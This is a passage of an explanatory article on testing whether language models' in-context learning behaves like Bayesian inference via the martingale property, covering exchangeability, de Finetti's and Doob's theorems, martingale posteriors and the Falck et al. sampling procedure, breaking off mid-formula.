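# Martingale property tests of in-context learning in large language models

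## In-context learning and the claim that it is Bayesian

In-context learning is a trained language model's adaptation to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Since 2021, several groups of researchers have proposed that this adaptation amounts to Bayesian inference, in which a forecaster starts with probabilities over possible explanations and revises them as data arrive. Tests of the martingale property check this proposal using only the model's outputs. The tester gives a model a list of data points, lets it extend the list with points it generates, and measures whether its forecasts stay the same on average, as they would for a Bayesian who regards the order of the points as irrelevant.

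### How a language model continues a list

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights so that it assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text.

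Language models can learn from examples in a prompt, even though nothing in this procedure refers to doing so. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt with one line on Albert Einstein being German and another on Mahatma Gandhi being Indian, which then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave the highest probability to "Polish". The two finished lines made it clear that the next word should be a nationality and not, say, an occupation. The same thing happens with "Cats are animals, pineapples are plants, mushrooms are", where the right continuation is "fungi" (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*).

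The examples can also be plain data. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which first applied the martingale test to language models, used prompts that describe independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and then list the results as ones and zeros. Given data points $Z_1, Z_2, \dots, Z_n$, the probabilities that the model assigns to the next one form its predictive distribution, $p(Z_{n+1} \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$. For a coin, this is a single number, the probability of heads. A data point such as 1.3 or a line from a patient's record takes several tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. An outsider can read these probabilities directly if the provider exposes them, or estimate them by sampling many continuations and counting the outcomes.

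### One coin, fifty tosses

Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown probability $\theta$ of landing heads, and 50 tosses give 15 heads. What is the chance of heads on the next toss?

A Bayesian begins with a prior, a probability distribution over $\theta$ that describes the forecaster's beliefs before the first toss. The uniform prior, written Beta(1,1), treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses for a given $\theta$, here $\theta^{15}(1-\theta)^{35}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ given the observed tosses.

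For coins the arithmetic is very light. A Beta($a$,$b$) distribution has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, so multiplying it by the likelihood only adds the number of heads to $a$ and the number of tails to $b$. Beta(1,1) becomes Beta(16,36). The forecast for the next toss is the average of $\theta$ over the posterior,

$$p(Z_{n+1}=1 \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=\int \theta\,\pi(\theta \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\,d\theta=\frac{a}{a+b}=\frac{16}{52}\approx 0.308 .$$

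The raw proportion of heads is 0.300. The uniform prior pulls the forecast slightly towards one half, as if the forecaster had seen one head and one tail before the experiment. If toss 51 comes up heads, the forecast rises to 17/53, or 0.321, and if it comes up tails, the forecast falls to 16/53, or 0.302. The posterior standard deviation, which measures the forecaster's remaining uncertainty about the coin, is about 0.063.

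Other priors give other forecasts from the same tosses. Someone who has handled many coins and holds a Beta(100,100) prior, which is concentrated near one half, forecasts heads with probability 115/250, or 0.46. Someone who knows that the coin came from a box with equal numbers of two types, one landing heads a third of the time and the other two thirds, gets odds of about a million to one in favor of the first type and a forecast of 0.333. All these forecasters are equally Bayesian because they combine a prior with evidence in the same way. An outsider who sees only the number 0.46 cannot tell whether the forecaster reasons badly or started from a different prior.

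### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Data are independent and identically distributed when every point comes from the same distribution and no point affects any other. Tosses of one coin fit this description for a forecaster who knows $\theta$, but they are not independent for one who doesn't. Under the uniform prior, the first toss has probability 1/2 of heads, but after one head the second has probability 2/3. The forecaster learns from data through this dependence, because if the tosses were independent under the forecaster's probabilities, the first fifty would carry no information about the fifty-first.

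A weaker property survives the ignorance of $\theta$. A sequence is exchangeable if its joint probability is the same in every order:

$$p(Z_1,\dots,Z_\ell)=p(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(\ell)})$$

for every length $\ell$ and every reordering $\sigma$. With the uniform prior, heads then tails has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and tails then heads has the same. In fifty tosses, any particular sequence with 15 heads has probability 15! × 35!/51!, wherever in the sequence the heads fall. Independent and identically distributed data are always exchangeable, whereas the coin of unknown bias shows that exchangeable data need not be independent.

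Ordinary prose is not exchangeable, because shuffling the words of a sentence produces a different sentence or none. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, therefore take care to specify the unit. A list of question-answer pairs may be exchangeable even though the tokens inside each pair must stay in order. In the literature on language models, exchangeability refers to the data points.

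In the late 1920s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about such sequences. An infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden parameter once and had then drawn all the data independently given that parameter. For every $n$,

$$p(Z_1=z_1,\dots,Z_n=z_n)=\int \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta)\right)\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The product inside the integral is the likelihood of independent data, and $\pi$ is a prior. For the coin above, $\pi$ is the uniform distribution and the formula gives the factorials in the previous paragraphs. The result requires an infinite sequence. For example, two draws without replacement from an urn with one red and one black ball are exchangeable, but a hidden parameter with independent draws cannot reproduce them, because independent draws would sometimes give the same colour twice.

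### Why forecasts are enough

De Finetti's theorem lets researchers frame the claim that a neural network performs Bayesian inference in terms of the probabilities it assigns to data, rather than a prior stored in its weights or a posterior in its activations. If the probabilities that a model assigns to sequences of data points are exchangeable at every length, then some prior and some likelihood exist for which its next-point forecasts are exactly the Bayesian ones. Conversely, any Bayesian model in which the data are independent given $\theta$ assigns exchangeable probabilities, because a product does not depend on the order of its factors. Falck and colleagues therefore take in-context learning on independent and identically distributed data to correspond to a Bayesian model of this kind if and only if the sequences it defines are exchangeable.

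Ye and Namkoong draw on de Finetti's work, and a later extension by Hewitt and Savage, to explain that the hidden parameter $\theta$ is a function of the infinite sequence of data. For a coin, $\theta$ is the long-run fraction of heads. Uncertainty about the coin's bias is therefore uncertainty about future tosses, and a language model can generate thousands of such tosses.

The theorem does not ensure that the prior it supplies is sensible, and a perfectly Bayesian model with a poor prior will forecast badly for a long time. The theorem also does not identify a mechanism, since two networks with identical forecasts are equally Bayesian in this sense, whatever computations produce them.

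### The early statements of the hypothesis

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, credits Xie and colleagues with first interpreting in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In their account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, which the model must infer to predict the text. Given a prompt, the model infers the concept that the examples share. They proved a version of this for an artificial training distribution, a mixture of hidden Markov models.

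A month later, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) published *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on synthetic data sets drawn from a prior they chose, and showed why the usual training objective should lead to Bayesian forecasts.

If a network trains on a very large number of coin-toss sequences, each from a coin whose bias was drawn from the uniform prior, then among the sequences that open with 15 heads in 50 tosses, the next toss is heads in 16/52 of cases. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. Over these sequences, a forecast of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.693, while a forecast of 16/52 has the lowest possible average, 0.617. Training therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer, although nobody has programmed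 Bayes' rule into it. In general, as Müller and colleagues show, the average penalty equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact Bayesian forecast to the network's forecast. This divergence is a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions, and it is zero only where they agree.

Their experiments supported this where the exact answer was available. For Gaussian processes, a family of priors over curves, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the fit improved with the number of synthetic data sets in training. *Universal priors* (2026) reports similar agreement when the training data came from mixtures of two, five or ten randomly generated priors. The transformer's estimates differed from the exact Bayesian estimates by much less than the exact estimates' own excess error. This comparison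 somewhat favors the transformer, because the experimenters selected cases in which that excess error was large. Still, the Bayesian description seems to be a good one for small networks trained on data from a known prior.

Researchers extended the Bayesian claim to language models trained on human text mostly through theory. In a 2022 blog post, "Implicit Bayesian inference in large language models", the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár connected Xie and colleagues' argument to exchangeability. Zhang and colleagues then proved, for a broad class of hidden-concept models, that a perfectly pretrained model performs Bayesian model averaging, which means that it averages the forecasts under each concept, weighted by that concept's posterior probability given the examples. The result does not depend on the network's architecture and has the same form as the coin calculation, with concepts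 in place of biases.

The Bayesian claim depends heavily on the model being "perfectly pretrained". *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* defines this condition as unlimited training data and compute, under which a model learns the pretraining distribution, and Wei (2025), in *Bayes-filtered transformers*, also describes an idealised limit. Real training stops well short of that. The content of the pretraining distribution matters too, because web text is not a collection of coin-toss records from a stated prior, and a prompt with fifty bare ones and zeros is an unusual document.

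*A Research Question*, an undated research note, shows how much this leaves open. It considers a network trained only on the two types of coin from the box described earlier, then given a long record from a fair coin. An exact Bayesian with the two-type prior will predict this coin poorly. Each extra head over tails doubles the odds on the second type, so a modest surplus either way drives the forecast close to one third or two thirds, when one half would be better. The network might copy this behaviour, improve on it, or produce nonsense. Its training loss hardly constrains which of these happens, because long records of this sort had almost no probability in training. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues including Huszár (2025) have since argued in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* that the Bayesian account falls short for compositional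 tasks.

Exchangeability can also be built into a model's architecture instead of learned in training. Korshunova, Degrave and colleagues designed a provably exchangeable recurrent network in *BRUNO*. The transformers of Müller and colleagues receive no information about the position of the observed points, so reordering the points cannot change the forecast. A general-purpose language model has to process word order and has no such guarantee. Tests are needed to find out whether it nevertheless treats a list of coin tosses as a Bayesian would.

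Testing whether a model's forecasts are Bayesian takes care because nobody knows the model's prior. A forecast of 0.35 after 15 heads in 50 tosses disagrees with the uniform prior but is close to the 23/66 (about 0.348) given by Beta(8,8), and any single forecast strictly between 0 and 1 fits some prior. Checking exchangeability directly would not require knowing the prior, but the check would have to cover sequences of every length, and 15 heads in 50 tosses can be arranged in about 2.25 trillion ways. A practical test therefore needs a property that an outsider can measure in the forecasts and that every Bayesian of this kind must satisfy, whatever the prior.

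## The martingale property and its relation to Bayesian prediction

One such property concerns a model's forecasts for different positions in the same list. After 50 coin tosses, a model gives a probability of heads for toss 51 and, less directly, for every later toss. A Bayesian who regards the order of the tosses as irrelevant gives heads the same probability on each of these later tosses, whatever the prior.

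### The definition, worked on the coin

Write $Z_{1:n}$ for the observed points $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$. In the definition that Falck and colleagues use, a model's predictive distributions satisfy the martingale property if

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

for all positive whole numbers $n$ and $k$, every value $z$ and every possible record of observations. The probabilist Olav Kallenberg considered this condition in 1988 as a weak form of symmetry. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004), in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, gave the first systematic treatment and coined the name "conditionally identically distributed" for sequences that satisfy it.

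A language model only outputs probabilities for the next point. Its probability for the point after that comes from averaging over what the next point might be:

$$p(Z_{n+2}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = \sum_{y} p(Z_{n+1}=y \mid Z_{1:n})\; p(Z_{n+2}=z \mid Z_{1:n}, Z_{n+1}=y).$$

The right-hand side is the average of the model's next-point forecasts after one imagined point, with each possible imagined point weighted by the probability the model assigns it. The forecast can therefore change after each imagined point, but the changes must average to zero. A martingale is any quantity whose expected next value, given its history, equals its present value. The usual example is the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair games.

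For the uniform-prior coin with 15 heads in 50 tosses, the forecast of 16/52, or 0.308, becomes 17/53 after an imagined head and 16/53 after an imagined tail. The weighted average is

$$\frac{16}{52}\cdot\frac{17}{53}+\frac{36}{52}\cdot\frac{16}{53}=\frac{16\,(17+36)}{52\cdot 53}=\frac{16}{52}.$$

Heads raises the forecast by 0.013 and tails lowers it by 0.006, but tails is 2.25 times as likely, so the expected change is zero. After two imagined tosses, the forecast is 18/54, 17/54 or 16/54, with probabilities 0.099, 0.418 and 0.483, and the average is again 0.308.

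If the equality holds on average over one imagined point from every possible history, it also holds over any number of imagined points, because each new point starts from a history to which the same equality applies.

The imagined tosses come from the forecaster's own probabilities, so they contain no information about the coin beyond the 50 real tosses and the prior. If a model's forecast nevertheless changes on average after the model generates data, Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

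### Why exchangeable forecasts have the property

The proof takes one swap. Suppose that a model assigns exchangeable probabilities, and consider the joint probability of the observed points and of a value $z$ at position $n+k$. It is a sum over everything that might occur at the positions in between:

$$p(z_{1:n}, Z_{n+k}=z)=\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}} p(z_{1:n},\,y_1,\,y_2,\dots,y_{k-1},\,z).$$

Exchangeability permits any reordering inside each term. Exchanging the entries at positions $n+1$ and $n+k$ gives

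$$\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}} p(z_{1:n},\,z,\,y_2,\dots,y_{k-1},\,y_1)=p(z_{1:n}, Z_{n+1}=z).$$

Dividing both sides by $p(z_{1:n})$ produces the martingale property. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

The same conclusion follows from the parameter, because the forecast for every future toss is the posterior average of $\theta$. Neither argument depends on a particular prior, so a single clear violation rules out every exchangeable model.

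### One fixed event and a later position

The martingale property is easy to confuse with an identity that holds for any sequence model. As tosses arrive, the model revises its probability for a fixed future event, such as heads at toss 60, from $p(Z_{60}=1 \mid Z_{1:50})$ to $p(Z_{60}=1 \mid Z_{1:51})$ and so on. Under the model's own probabilities, these revisions average to zero, by the same law of total probability that gave the formula for two steps ahead. A language model satisfies this identity by construction because it generates a sequence point by point, so a test of the identity would find no violations.

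The property tested in language models compares two different positions given the same data. Imagine a model that gives heads a probability of 0.308 at toss 51. For toss 52 it gives 0.35 if toss 51 was heads and 0.33 if it was tails. Its present probability of heads at toss 52 is then

$$0.308\times 0.35+0.692\times 0.33\approx 0.336.$$

The 0.336 probability of heads at toss 52 is already an average over the possible outcomes of toss 51, so the fixed-event identity holds and the model's predictions are consistent with the laws of probability. However, the model violates the martingale property because it assigns a higher probability to heads at toss 52 (0.336) than at toss 51 (0.308).

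Forecasts need to satisfy the martingale property only when the forecaster has reason to treat the data points as exchangeable. In other cases, forecasts for different future points should sometimes differ. Someone predicting daily temperatures in April expects later days to be warmer, and a Bayesian who believes that a coin is wearing down will assign different probabilities of heads to different tosses.

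### A rule that passes the test without being exchangeable

The implication runs in one direction only. Let $\theta_n$ be the forecast of heads after $n$ tosses, with the subscript distinguishing it from the unknown bias $\theta$, and suppose that a forecaster updates by the rule

$$\theta_{n+1}=(1-a)\,\theta_n+a\,Z_{n+1},$$

where $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Each new toss pulls the forecast towards 1 or towards 0. Since $Z_{n+1}$ equals 1 with probability $\theta_n$ in the forecaster's own view, the average of the new forecast is $(1-a)\theta_n+a\theta_n=\theta_n$. The rule has the martingale property for any weight, and the weight may even change from toss to toss according to a fixed schedule.

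The Bayesian with a uniform prior also uses this rule. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the forecast is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, and the next toss updates it with weight $a=1/(n+3)$. At $n=50$ the weight is 1/53, which gives the 17/53 and 16/53 above.

Under exchangeability, the first weight determines all the later ones. Suppose the forecaster gives weight $a$ to one toss and $a'$ to the next. Heads then tails gives the forecast $(1-a')(1-a)\theta_n+(1-a')a$, while tails then heads gives $(1-a')(1-a)\theta_n+a'$. Exchangeability requires these to be equal, so $a'=a/(1+a)$, and $1/a$ must grow by one with each toss. The uniform prior's first weight is $1/3$, so its only possible schedule is $1/(n+3)$.

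A constant weight violates the condition because recent tosses count for more, as in exponential smoothing. With $a=0.1$ and a forecast of 0.308, heads then tails gives 0.339, while tails then heads gives 0.349. The average forecast still stays constant when each toss is drawn from the forecaster's current forecast.

Berti and colleagues give a more general version with an urn. Someone draws a ball from an urn of white and red balls, puts it back, and adds more balls of the same colour. If the number added is the same each time, the colours form an exchangeable sequence. Starting with one ball of each colour and adding one per draw gives the uniform-prior coin. If the number added varies on a fixed schedule, the sequence is no longer exchangeable but still has the martingale property. For example, starting with two balls and adding two, then four, then eight, and so on, gives the constant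 weight $a=1/2$.

In the long run, the constant-weight forecaster becomes certain. Heads raises the forecast by $a(1-\theta_n)$ and tails lowers it by $a\theta_n$. Because $a$ is constant, these steps can shrink to zero only if the forecast approaches 0 or 1. A theorem discussed below guarantees that the forecast converges, so its limit must be 0 or 1. The average over sample paths stays at 0.308, so about 31 per cent of the paths end in unbroken heads and the other 69 per cent in unbroken tails. This is an absurd belief about a coin that has landed heads 15 times in 50 tosses, but no check of the average forecast can detect it.

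### What exchangeability requires in full

Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini found the exact conditions on forecasts that make a sequence exchangeable. As Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, restate their theorem, two symmetries are necessary and together sufficient, and both must hold at every length $n$:

- *Symmetry in the past data.* The forecast for $Z_{n+1}$ is the same for every order of the observed points.
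- *Symmetry between the next two points.* Given the observed points, the probability of $y$ followed by $z$ equals the probability of $z$ followed by $y$.

These two symmetries suffice because any reordering of a list can be made by swapping neighbouring points. The second symmetry allows each swap, and the first ensures that the swap leaves all later forecasts unchanged.

The martingale property follows from the symmetry between the next two points. Summing the probability of $y$ followed by $z$ over all values of $y$ gives the forecast for $Z_{n+2}$, and summing the reversed pair over $y$ gives the forecast for $Z_{n+1}$, so symmetry makes the two forecasts equal. The property does not restrict how forecasts depend on the order of past data, which is why the constant-weight rule can satisfy it even though its forecasts depend on that order.

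For coin tosses, the martingale property is equivalent to symmetry between the next two tosses. The only mixed pairs are heads-tails and tails-heads, and they are equally likely exactly when both positions have the same probability of heads. The constant-weight rule also has this symmetry. With a forecast of 0.308 and $a=0.1$, for example, each mixed pair has probability 0.192. A coin forecaster that has the martingale property and ignores the order of past tosses is therefore fully exchangeable.

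The martingale property is weaker when there are three or more possible values. Suppose the first draw is red, green or blue with equal probability. If it is red, every later draw is green; if it is green, every later draw is blue; and if it is blue, every later draw is red. Given any past that can occur, all future draws have the same distribution, which is all the martingale property requires. But red then green has probability 1/3, while green then red has probability zero, so the sequence is not exchangeable.

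*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for prompts that pair inputs with answers. The prediction must stay the same when the examples are shuffled and when it is averaged over imagined answers to additional questions. The paper describes both conditions as necessary for exchangeability and notes that simply prompting a language model does not ensure either. An order-sensitivity test checks the first condition and the martingale test checks the second, so a model can pass one test and fail the other.

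Kallenberg proved that a sequence with the martingale property is exchangeable if it is also stationary, meaning that any block of consecutive points has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. The constant-weight rule is not stationary. Starting from a forecast of one half with $a=0.1$, the first two tosses match with probability 0.55, whereas two neighbouring tosses far along the path match almost always. Fortini and Petrone describe a forecaster of this kind as assuming a particular form of change over time, in which the distribution at each single position stays the same while the relations between positions change.

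The other route is a theorem by Berti and colleagues that a sequence is exchangeable if and only if it has the martingale property in every reordering of finitely many of its points. The constant-weight forecaster that starts from one half fails this condition when the third toss is read first. Given heads at toss 3, toss 2 was heads with probability 0.5545 and toss 1 with probability 0.55. The difference is small, but an exchangeable sequence would have none.

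Berti and colleagues also proved that if a sequence has the property, the points far along it, taken as a new sequence, come arbitrarily close in distribution to an exchangeable sequence. *On a notion of partially conditionally identically distributed sequences* (2016) mentions that competition and selection may break exchangeability in a real system that still approaches an exchangeable steady state. For the constant-weight rule, the limit is a run of identical tosses, which is trivially exchangeable. The theorem thus guarantees a hidden parameter in de Finetti's sense in the limit, but it implies little about forecasts after 50 tosses, and the parameter may be a strange one.

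### Doob's theorem and where forecasts settle

The American mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale confined to a bounded range converges. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so if a model has the martingale property, its forecast of heads approaches a limit $\theta_\infty$ along almost every sample path. The limit differs from path to path, and its average is the present forecast:

$$\theta_n=\mathbb{E}[\theta_\infty \mid Z_{1:n}].$$

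The reason is roughly that a bounded martingale can move only a limited amount in total. Its successive steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of the forecast after $m$ imagined points equals the sum of the expected squared steps. A number between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.308 has a variance of at most 0.308 × 0.692, or about 0.213. The squared steps must therefore have a finite sum, so the forecast cannot keep swinging back and forth by a fixed amount.

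For the coin with a uniform prior, the standard deviation of the forecast across sample paths can be calculated exactly. It is 0.044 after 50 imagined tosses, 0.062 after 1,000, and 0.063 in the limit. The limit equals the posterior standard deviation of the coin's bias from the previous section, and a result Doob proved in 1949 explains why. For a Bayesian model with independent data given $\theta$, under mild conditions, the posterior mean converges to the value of $\theta$ that generated the simulated data. A statistician can therefore draw a value from the posterior either directly or by simulating an endless sequence of future tosses and noting where the forecast settles.

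Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, illustrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1. With a standard normal prior on the mean, the posterior mean was 1.84. They then added 1,000 simulated observations to the data, recalculating the posterior mean after each one, and repeated this many times. The final posterior means had nearly the same distribution as the exact posterior, which is normal with mean 1.84 and variance 1/11.

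The theorem concerns paths that the model generates itself, so it does not imply that the forecast converges to the true bias of a real coin. For example, a forecaster that always predicts 0.9 has the martingale property and converges immediately, but it learns nothing from the data.

### The martingale posterior

Fong and colleagues turned Doob's argument into a method of inference. They start from the forecasts instead of a prior and a likelihood, and like Ye and Namkoong they attribute uncertainty about a parameter to missing observations. The procedure, which they named predictive resampling, has four steps:

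1. Draw a point from the forecast based on the observed data.
2. Append it to the data, update the forecast, and draw the next point.
3. Continue until the quantity of interest, such as a mean, a median or the forecast itself, has settled.
4. Return to the original data and repeat the whole process to obtain many settled values.

The distribution of these values is the martingale posterior. When the forecasts come from a prior and a likelihood in the usual way, it is the same as the ordinary posterior, a result that *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) also traces to Doob. The construction also works for other forecasting rules. Fong and colleagues require that the forecasts converge and that the average of their limit equals the forecast from the observed data, so that resampling expresses uncertainty without adding information or bias. The martingale property guarantees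 both, and they regard it as a replacement for exchangeability when nobody has written down a prior.

Their simplest example is a forecaster who predicts using only the observed frequencies. After 15 heads in 50 tosses, the forecast is 0.300. Each imagined toss counts the same as a real one, so the next forecast is 16/51 or 15/51. Across repeated simulations, the forecasts converge to values with a Beta(15,35) distribution, which is very close to the Beta(16,36) posterior from the uniform prior. This procedure is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. Bradley Efron's ordinary bootstrap also draws from the observed frequencies but keeps them fixed.

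Statisticians have since extended the approach to quantile regression, time series and mixture models (*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models*, 2026). The approach appeals to researchers who study language models because a language model provides forecasts but no explicit prior. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to a model's probabilities over the options of a multiple-choice question. These probabilities also lie between 0 and 1, so Doob's theorem applies to them if they have the martingale property.

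### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A forecast of 0.308 leaves the next toss uncertain for two reasons. The forecaster does not know the coin's bias, and even someone who knew it could not say how the coin will land. The first kind of uncertainty is epistemic and more data can reduce it. The second is aleatoric, and would remain after any number of tosses. The martingale posterior separates them through the variance of the next toss:

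$$\underbrace{\theta_n(1-\theta_n)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta_\infty(1-\theta_\infty)\mid Z_{1:n}]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta_\infty\mid Z_{1:n})}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The identity requires the average of $\theta_\infty$ to equal $\theta_n$. If a model lacks the martingale property, the limit $\theta_\infty$ may not exist. If it does exist, its average may differ from the forecast $\theta_n$, and then the two parts do not add up to the uncertainty in that forecast.

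Three forecasters can agree on 0.308 for the next toss, all satisfy the martingale property, and still hold completely different beliefs about the coin:

| Forecaster | Where the forecast settles | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, after 15 heads in 50 tosses | Spread around 0.308 as Beta(16,36) | 0.004 | 0.209 |
| Certain that the bias is 0.308 | 0.308 | 0 | 0.213 |
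| Constant weight $a=0.1$ | 0 or 1 | 0.213 | 0 |

Jayasekera and colleagues give the same split for entropy, another measure of uncertainty. The entropy of the forecast equals the average entropy that would remain if $\theta$ were known, plus the information the next point is expected to provide about $\theta$. For the uniform-prior coin after 50 tosses, the total is 0.617 nats, of which just under 0.01 is epistemic, so nearly all the uncertainty about the next toss comes from the coin's randomness.

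The epistemic variance depends on how strongly the forecast responds to new data. Fortini and Petrone show that for large $n$, under certain conditions, it is approximately $1/n$ times the average squared value of $n$ times the update. For the uniform-prior coin, the approximation gives 0.213/50, or 0.0043, close to the exact 0.0040. A forecaster with weights half as large, about $1/(2n)$, would still have the martingale property, but its epistemic variance would be about a quarter of the Bayesian's, so a forecaster can have the property and still be overconfident. Jayasekera and colleagues raise the related objection that without a guarantee of exchangeability, the uncertainty in a martingale posterior may not match that of any coherent Bayesian model. The constant-weight rule is an extreme case of this mismatch.

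A single forecast is not enough to tell which of these forecasters produced it. Falck and colleagues point out that the distribution of the hidden parameter becomes identifiable only from sample paths, where it appears in the dependence between successive points. For an exchangeable coin model, the covariance of any two future tosses equals the posterior variance of the bias. With the uniform prior, the next two tosses are both heads with probability 16/52 × 17/53, or 0.0987, which exceeds the square of 16/52 by the covariance, 0.0040. A forecaster certain of the bias generates tosses with no covariance. For the constant-weight rule, the covariance of the next two tosses is 0.021, only a tenth of the variance that the forecast eventually reaches, and later pairs on the same paths have a larger covariance. Sample paths can therefore distinguish this rule from an exchangeable model, even though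 its average forecast never changes.

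## How the test is run and what it can detect

The martingale property equates averages over everything a model might generate next. A sequence of 100 further coin tosses has about $10^{30}$ possible outcomes, so a tester has to sample some of them and allow for sampling error. Falck and colleagues designed a procedure that does this using only the text a model generates.

### From prompt to sample paths

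The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a prompt that describes how the data arose and then lists $n$ observed points.
2. Generate $m$ further points by predictive resampling, which gives one sample path.
3. Return to the observed points, shuffle them, and generate another path. Repeat until there are $J$ paths.
4. Discard paths whose values are outlying.
5. Compute two statistics from the remaining paths and compare each with the values that a reference Bayesian model produces.

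Falck and colleagues ran the test on coin tosses with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and on draws from normal distributions with means of −1, 0 and 1. For both, they used $n$ of 20, 50 and 100, paths of length $n/2$ or $2n$, and $J=200$. A third experiment used short written patient records, with 80 paths. The paper's main text gives $n=80$ and $m=40$ for this experiment, but the appendix gives $n=100$ and $m=50$.

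The opening instruction tells the model that the points are independent and identically distributed, and it supplies the likelihood. For coins, it describes tosses that come up 1 with an unknown probability. For normal draws, it specifies a fixed but unknown mean and a variance of one. The model then has to supply only a prior. Without the instruction, a model could reasonably treat the list as a series with a trend, and a changing forecast would be correct. The instruction rules out this reading only if the model interprets it correctly, so a weak model may fail the test because it has misinterpreted the task.

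The researchers also tried replacing the digits with random words, such as "tiger" for 1 and "hedgehog" for 0, and found no important difference. They tried putting spaces between the digits of each number, as others had done to forecast time series, but decided against it because GPT-2 often began producing unrelated text. The normal draws are harder for a model than the coin tosses because a number such as −1.3 takes several tokens, and the model has to get the relation between them right.

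Falck and colleagues suppose that a model has some small probability $p$ of abandoning the task at each point, for example by slipping into a different kind of text. The probability of at least one lapse in a path of $m$ points is then $1-(1-p)^m$. With $p=0.01$, this is 22 per cent for 25 points and 63 per cent for 100. A very long path would therefore show a violation in almost any approximate learner, so finding one would be uninformative. They kept most of their tests short for this reason, having often seen such failures on long paths in early experiments.

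### Making generated points look like observed ones

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) notes that reordering an unordered set of examples can change a language model's next-token probabilities. If every path started from the same order, the result might be specific to that order. Shuffling the observed points before each path gives a single result that averages over many orders.

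Shuffling cannot create a violation on average, because a model with the martingale property has it for every order. But shuffling can hide a violation if the forecast tends to rise after some orders and fall after others, since the two effects may cancel. When Falck and colleagues measure the spread of the paths, they keep one order fixed because differences between orders would add to it.

The model must also be unable to distinguish the observed points from those it has generated. Plain text meets this requirement because a list of ones and zeros doesn't record where each entry came from. Falck and colleagues could use plain text with Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5.

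A chat interface marks which parts of a conversation came from the user and which from the model. A Bayesian who knew that tosses 51 to 75 were its own guesses would ignore them, so its forecast would not change and it would pass the test whether or not it could learn from real tosses. A model might instead give too much weight to its own earlier output, or try to vary its answers. In either case, the test would measure how the model treats its own messages rather than how it learns from a list of data.

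GPT-4 was available only through a chat interface, so Falck and colleagues requested one point at a time, copied it into the user's part of the prompt and sent the longer prompt as a new request. The model therefore always received a single list that appeared to come from the user. This method needs one request per point instead of one per path, so 200 paths of 100 tosses take 20,000 requests. For this reason, they tested GPT-4 only on the patient records and on coins with at most 50 observed tosses.

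### Two checks from one equation

Both statistics come from a restatement of the martingale property, which Falck and colleagues give as their Proposition 1. Take a history that ends at position $n'$ and consists of the $n$ observed points and any points generated since. Under the martingale property, a function $g$ of the data has the same expected value at the next position, $n'+1$, as at any later position $n'+k$. Now multiply the difference between the two by some quantity $h$ that depends only on the generated part of the history. Once the history is known, $h$ is a fixed number, so the expected product is still zero. Averaging over all the histories that the model might generate gives

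$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(g(Z_{n'+k})-g(Z_{n'+1})\big)\,h(Z_{n+1:n'})\,\big|\,Z_{1:n}\big]=0 .$$

Conversely, if the equation is true for every $g$ and $h$, the model has the martingale property from the observed data onwards. To see why, let $h$ equal 1 on some set of histories and 0 on all others. The equation then means that the forecast does not drift, on average, over that set. This is true for any set of histories, so the forecast does not drift on average after any history.

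No experiment can cover every function, so Falck and colleagues chose two simple cases. For the first, they set $h=1$ and compare the two halves of each path:

$$T_{1,g}=\frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\Big(g\big(z^{(j)}_{n+i}\big)-g\big(z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2}\big)\Big),$$

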